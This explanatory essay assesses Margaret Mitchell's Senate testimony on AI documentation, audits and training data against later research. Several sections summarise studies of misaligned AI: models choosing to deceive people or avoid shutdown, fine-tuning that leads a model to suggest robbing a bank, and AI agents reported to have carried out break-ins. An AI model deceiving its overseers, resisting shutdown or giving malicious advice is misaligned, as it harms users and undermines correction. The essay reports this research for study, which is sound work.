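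Companies may also describe themselves too favourably. Mitchell told the senators that large firms have an incentive to report that their systems work well without explaining when and for whom. Her 2018 paper acknowledged that a model card's reliability depends on its author's integrity, and recommended outside audits as well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring how fully developers report their tests, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers may treat a high score for completeness as evidence that the tests themselves were good. Outsiders already do most of the checking after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 248 sources that reported social impact evaluations after a model's release, 211 of them entirely from third parties.

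### What the law now requires

Several documentation requirements have taken effect since Mitchell testified. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

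California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved in them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, which partly answers the worry about flattering documentation.

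These rules come close to her requests on transparency but not on fairness. None of the three duties would make a developer publish the separate figures for women and men in the cancer example. The nearest equivalent is in Annex IV of the AI Act, which will require developers of high-risk systems to document performance for the specific groups each system is meant to serve. The annex uses the word "accuracy", despite the problem Mitchell described. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

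It is too early to tell whether requiring documentation works better than encouraging it. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on their index than others, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The index also came out before the Californian laws took effect. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* examined 16 notable publicly downloadable models and found that none came with a full account of how its training data was put together.

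### Auditors inside companies

When Senator Dick Durbin asked whether the government had the expertise to regulate AI, Mitchell suggested that officials bound by confidentiality agreements could "lift the hood" by working inside a company or auditing it. She thought the government could hire suitable people, but that pay would be a problem because big technology companies were offering packages of a million dollars.

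Senator Alex Padilla asked about a more limited arrangement. According to Hendrix's transcript, OpenAI and Anthropic had recently agreed to share their models with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, for testing before and after release. Mitchell welcomed the agreement because independent tests could hold companies to their public statements. She worried only that someone might pose as a researcher and misuse the access. Toner also approved, but said that success would depend on details such as timing and what the testers could see. She expected much of the work to happen in private, making it hard for outsiders to judge.

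Testing a finished model can reveal a gap like the one in the cancer detector, but not whether the developer looked for it before starting work. An auditor inside the company could check that if she could see dated records and talk to the staff who wrote them. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that only some of the companies they assessed allowed even the simpler kind of access, letting outsiders test their models before release.

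## Can harm be foreseen from a model's training data?

An auditor with access to a company's training data still has to interpret it, and Mitchell told the senators that nobody really knows how. When Senator Padilla asked her to explain the problem simply, she compared it to baking, according to Hendrix's transcript. A baker knows roughly what an extra egg will do to a cake. In AI development, the data are the ingredients and training is the cooking, but developers have no recipes and little idea what each ingredient contributes.

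She still thought developers could foresee much of the harm. Mitchell wrote that if the training data includes pictures of children, the model can probably generate pictures of children. If it includes discriminatory opinions or instructions for hacking, developers should expect those as well. She applied the same reasoning to the most extreme fears about AI. She thought a system was most likely to activate weapons while lying about it if its training data contained similar material.

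Mitchell argued that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about human extinction need much the same research. She wanted controlled tests of which data produces which behaviour, repeated as models grow. A developer might train two models in the same way, leaving a certain kind of text out of one model's training data, and then compare them. Researchers call this an ablation study, and Mitchell complained that the industry had almost forgotten the method in its rush for more data.

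The public funding she requested would pay for such tests. She wanted Congress to fund university grants and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to keep supporting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which helps researchers outside the richest companies take part in AI research. She cited machine translation as a precedent because it improved with grants from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that journalists whose articles go into the data should be among the creators who are paid for their work.

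Mitchell said researchers agree that a model can learn to imitate what is in its training data. They disagree about emergent behaviour, meaning abilities or conduct with no obvious counterpart in that data. Anyone trying to rule out a harm by controlling the data has to consider both possibilities.

### Did an AI teach itself Bengali?

Mitchell thought the public had been misled about emergence, citing PaLM, a Google language model. News media and company publicity had suggested that an AI system could translate English into Bengali without being trained on Bengali. "This is simply not so," she wrote. A Google blog post claimed more narrowly that PaLM had not been trained on "parallel sentences" in the two languages, or sentences paired with their translations. She doubted that too, because developers rarely know their data well enough to say.

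A model could learn Bengali from Bengali text and English from English text, and work out how they correspond without reading any translations. That would be impressive, but the model would still have learned Bengali from its training data. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM lists Bengali among the training languages, at a small fraction of 1% of the text. The model was trained on 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so even 0.01% would be 78 million tokens.

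Mitchell was therefore right about the popular version of the story, but the narrower claim is harder to judge. In 2023, the Google researchers Briakou, Cherry and Foster reported that PaLM's data contained over 30 million translation pairs across at least 44 languages. We can't tell from the total how many were in Bengali, but it is a good reason to distrust the word "never".

### Leaving things out

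In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to the one Mitchell had proposed. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and others on text filtered to remove documents flagged for potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject removed from their training data when they had no list of answers to choose from. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the ordinary model. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards added to a finished model usually fail after a few hundred.

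Filtering left one large gap, because a filtered model could still use an answer if the researchers supplied a passage containing it. Removing knowledge from the training data therefore offers less protection once a model can search the web. The questions were also a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. Even so, the results are good evidence for Mitchell's claim as it applies to facts.

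Foreseeing a model's conduct is more complicated. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied how much text about AI systems behaving well or badly its models were trained on. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good action and a bad one in situations where an AI could, for example, deceive people or avoid being shut down. They had written the added text to match some of these situations and left others out of it as a check.

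| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, matched situations | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training data clearly affected behaviour, as Mitchell said it would. But adding stories of bad AI made little difference, and none in new situations. The ordinary model's 45% is also hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random would score 50%.

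Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same further training in being helpful and safe. Afterwards, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. A developer who assumed that bad text always leads to bad conduct would have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. The benefit of stories about good AI also lasted. The model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model, when both were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

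To explain the pattern, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a filter can remove a precise scientific fact because it comes from few documents. They suggest that a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. The two studies are not independent, since O'Brien worked on both and they used the same ordinary model. Neither tested whether the pattern holds as models grow, which was part of Mitchell's proposal.

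### Data that looks harmless

The main challenge to Mitchell's claim comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using about 6,000 examples for each subject. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors in the advice caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

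A person reading a file of bad car advice would not find a bank robbery in it. The purpose of the examples seems to matter as well as their content. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original researchers did not get the effect from insecure code presented as educational. Counting the security flaws in each dataset would therefore have been a poor way to predict the effect.

Mitchell could reasonably reply that the model's training data included plenty of villains even before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suspect that such patterns form during the original training. If so, the bad behavior did have a counterpart in the data, but that does little to help predict it, because almost any large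 collection of web text includes villains.

These datasets were also mostly artificial. Text written by people rarely had the same effect, and 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the damage from training on insecure code. Harm is also difficult to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misconduct could differ considerably in what they did wrong.

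Subliminal learning seems to be an even harder case for Mitchell's view. Researchers tell one model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a second model on them. The second model sometimes says its favourite animal is a cat, even though no inspection of the lists would find any mention of cats.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect is fragile. It occurred when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instruction that tells a model what it is. In one test, a model named wolves 50% of the time with the instruction used in training and 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues studied only models that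 anyone can download, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Subliminal learning is therefore an exception to Mitchell's rule, though perhaps not a common one.

### Forecasting before training

Mitchell's larger hope was that developers could predict a model's behaviour before building it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried this with fine-tuning data that contained hidden preferences. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o's judgements of the text predicted any of the changes. The researchers then recorded the model's average internal activity as it processed the data, added that activity while it answered test questions, and treated the answers as a forecast. The table gives the share of answers that named each subject when they asked one model for its favourite animal, leader or place.

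| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The United Kingdom | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The forecast was good for pandas and the United Kingdom, but it was far too low for Reagan and went in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers reported the best result from a range of settings, so a real forecast might do worse. They also used LoRA, so it is unclear how well the results would carry over to ordinary training.

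Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied the side effects of teaching a model good values. They cite research in which models trained to be more empathetic also became more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In their own experiments, they trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effect of each on 66 values. They then tested whether similar values changed together.

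Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely correlated with the results, at 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Similarity in the models' internal activity correlated much more strongly, at 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

These findings point to a problem with Mitchell's other main remedy, dataset documentation. A written description of a dataset could be honest and complete and still miss what will change the model. An auditor may also need to run the model on the data, or train small versions of it, which takes money and computing power.

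Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip for each of their models, or about $50,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. They did part of the work on a publicly funded British supercomputer. The leading models cost vastly more to train. Mitchell's case for public research money is stronger than her claim that the science would be "rather straightforward".

### General models and autonomous agents

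Developers could train a model on less if learning from everything makes its behaviour hard to predict. Mitchell called "general purpose" a myth. In her view, a general system is one whose tasks nobody has specified, not one that works for everything. At the hearing, she said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. She suggested building models for specific tasks, because developers could analyse their inputs and outputs more rigorously and keep the models within the areas where they are meant to help.

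General models have since improved so much that, by late 2026, the same model can write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems, so calling its generality a myth now seems like a dispute about wording. Her practical point is stronger, since a hospital still needs to know whether a general model can find cancer in its own patients. But training a model for a narrow purpose can have broad effects. GPT-4o learned only bad car advice in its last round of training, and became worse at much else. Mitchell would presumably prefer a model built from the start on carefully chosen data. The biology experiment suggests a compromise, in which developers train a general model but leave out a few dangerous subjects.

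In 2025, Mitchell and three Hugging Face colleagues published "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed", a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, the paper sets out a scale of autonomy, from simple programs that process a model's output to agents that make their own plans in unpredictable environments. Risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. Shortly after the paper came out, a Chinese start-up released an agent called Manus and advertised it as fully autonomous. Mitchell called it "an example of the things I was worried about".

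Her warning seemed even more justified after companies disclosed in September 2026 that AI agents had carried out break-ins, but it did not come from studying training data. According to the interview, some of these risks are not necessarily inherent to the models, because they depend on what people allow a system to do. Mitchell's chart of users and contexts is better suited to finding such risks than any analysis of the training data.

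Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, also has a stake in agents because it publishes smolagents, a kit for building them. She praised the kit in the same interview and said it runs agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do, and includes guidance for developers on keeping human oversight.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The hearing also covered a case in which companies were slow to act on data known to be dangerous. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding about 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images. Outside experts had confirmed about 1,000 of them. Developers had used part of the index to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator that anyone could download.

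Blumenthal raised the report and asked what AI companies should do. Mitchell answered that she had helped invent ways to search datasets for problematic content, but that her work "falls on deaf ears". She suggested that the government help Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages for general use, to check its data before releasing it.

Harris then turned to Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, which he believed was among the companies that had signed a set of principles on keeping abuse material out of AI. Yet he said that for months nobody had made a serious effort to remove the models. A few weeks before the hearing, he had contacted several companies for an article, and Runway, which people identified as the developer of version 1.5, took its copy off Hugging Face. He wasn't sure whether he had prompted this. Users then uploaded dozens more copies, and Hugging Face and another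 site, Civitai, chose to leave other versions up. He asked, "Why let someone upload something called Stable Diffusion 1.5?"

Mitchell said that she hadn't been aware of this and that it was important for her to know. She added that possessing such images is a crime, so a researcher who searches a dataset for them may break several laws. A cautious search, she said, may also lead a company to censor material it should have kept. She asked for the government's help. In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce such images.

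The bind is real, but it does not answer Harris's point, because Stanford had already done the searching and Hugging Face could have removed a model by name without anyone looking at an illegal image. Better science would not have solved this problem, which was the lack of a decision to remove the model.

The exchange also bears on Mitchell's claim, made to the senators just before it, that ethics staff are usually absent when companies make critical decisions. She described Hugging Face as having a "culture of transparency and collaboration", yet as its chief ethics scientist she did not know about a widely reported problem on its own site. A company that hosts models has a commercial reason to keep popular ones, though Harris offered no evidence that this was the motive. Content moderation may also not have been part of Mitchell's job. In either case, employing a respected ethicist did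 not ensure that the relevant information reached her.

### Degrees of openness

Blumenthal asked how to think about open-source AI, which people can download and modify. Mitchell objected to treating systems as either open or closed. She described a "gradient of openness" and said the right point on it depends on the harm a developer can foresee. Hugging Face can require people to give personal information or show a certificate of training before they download a model or dataset.

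Harris replied that a company can never take back a model it has released, and he opposed any exemption for open models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an example that supports his point, since restrictions on downloading might have helped at the start but could do little about copies people already had. A safeguard for an open model has to be part of the model itself, which is why filtering the training data looks promising. But O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps of training is not much for a determined attacker. Finding good material to train on may be harder, and they note that the biology dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, as part of a larger collection.
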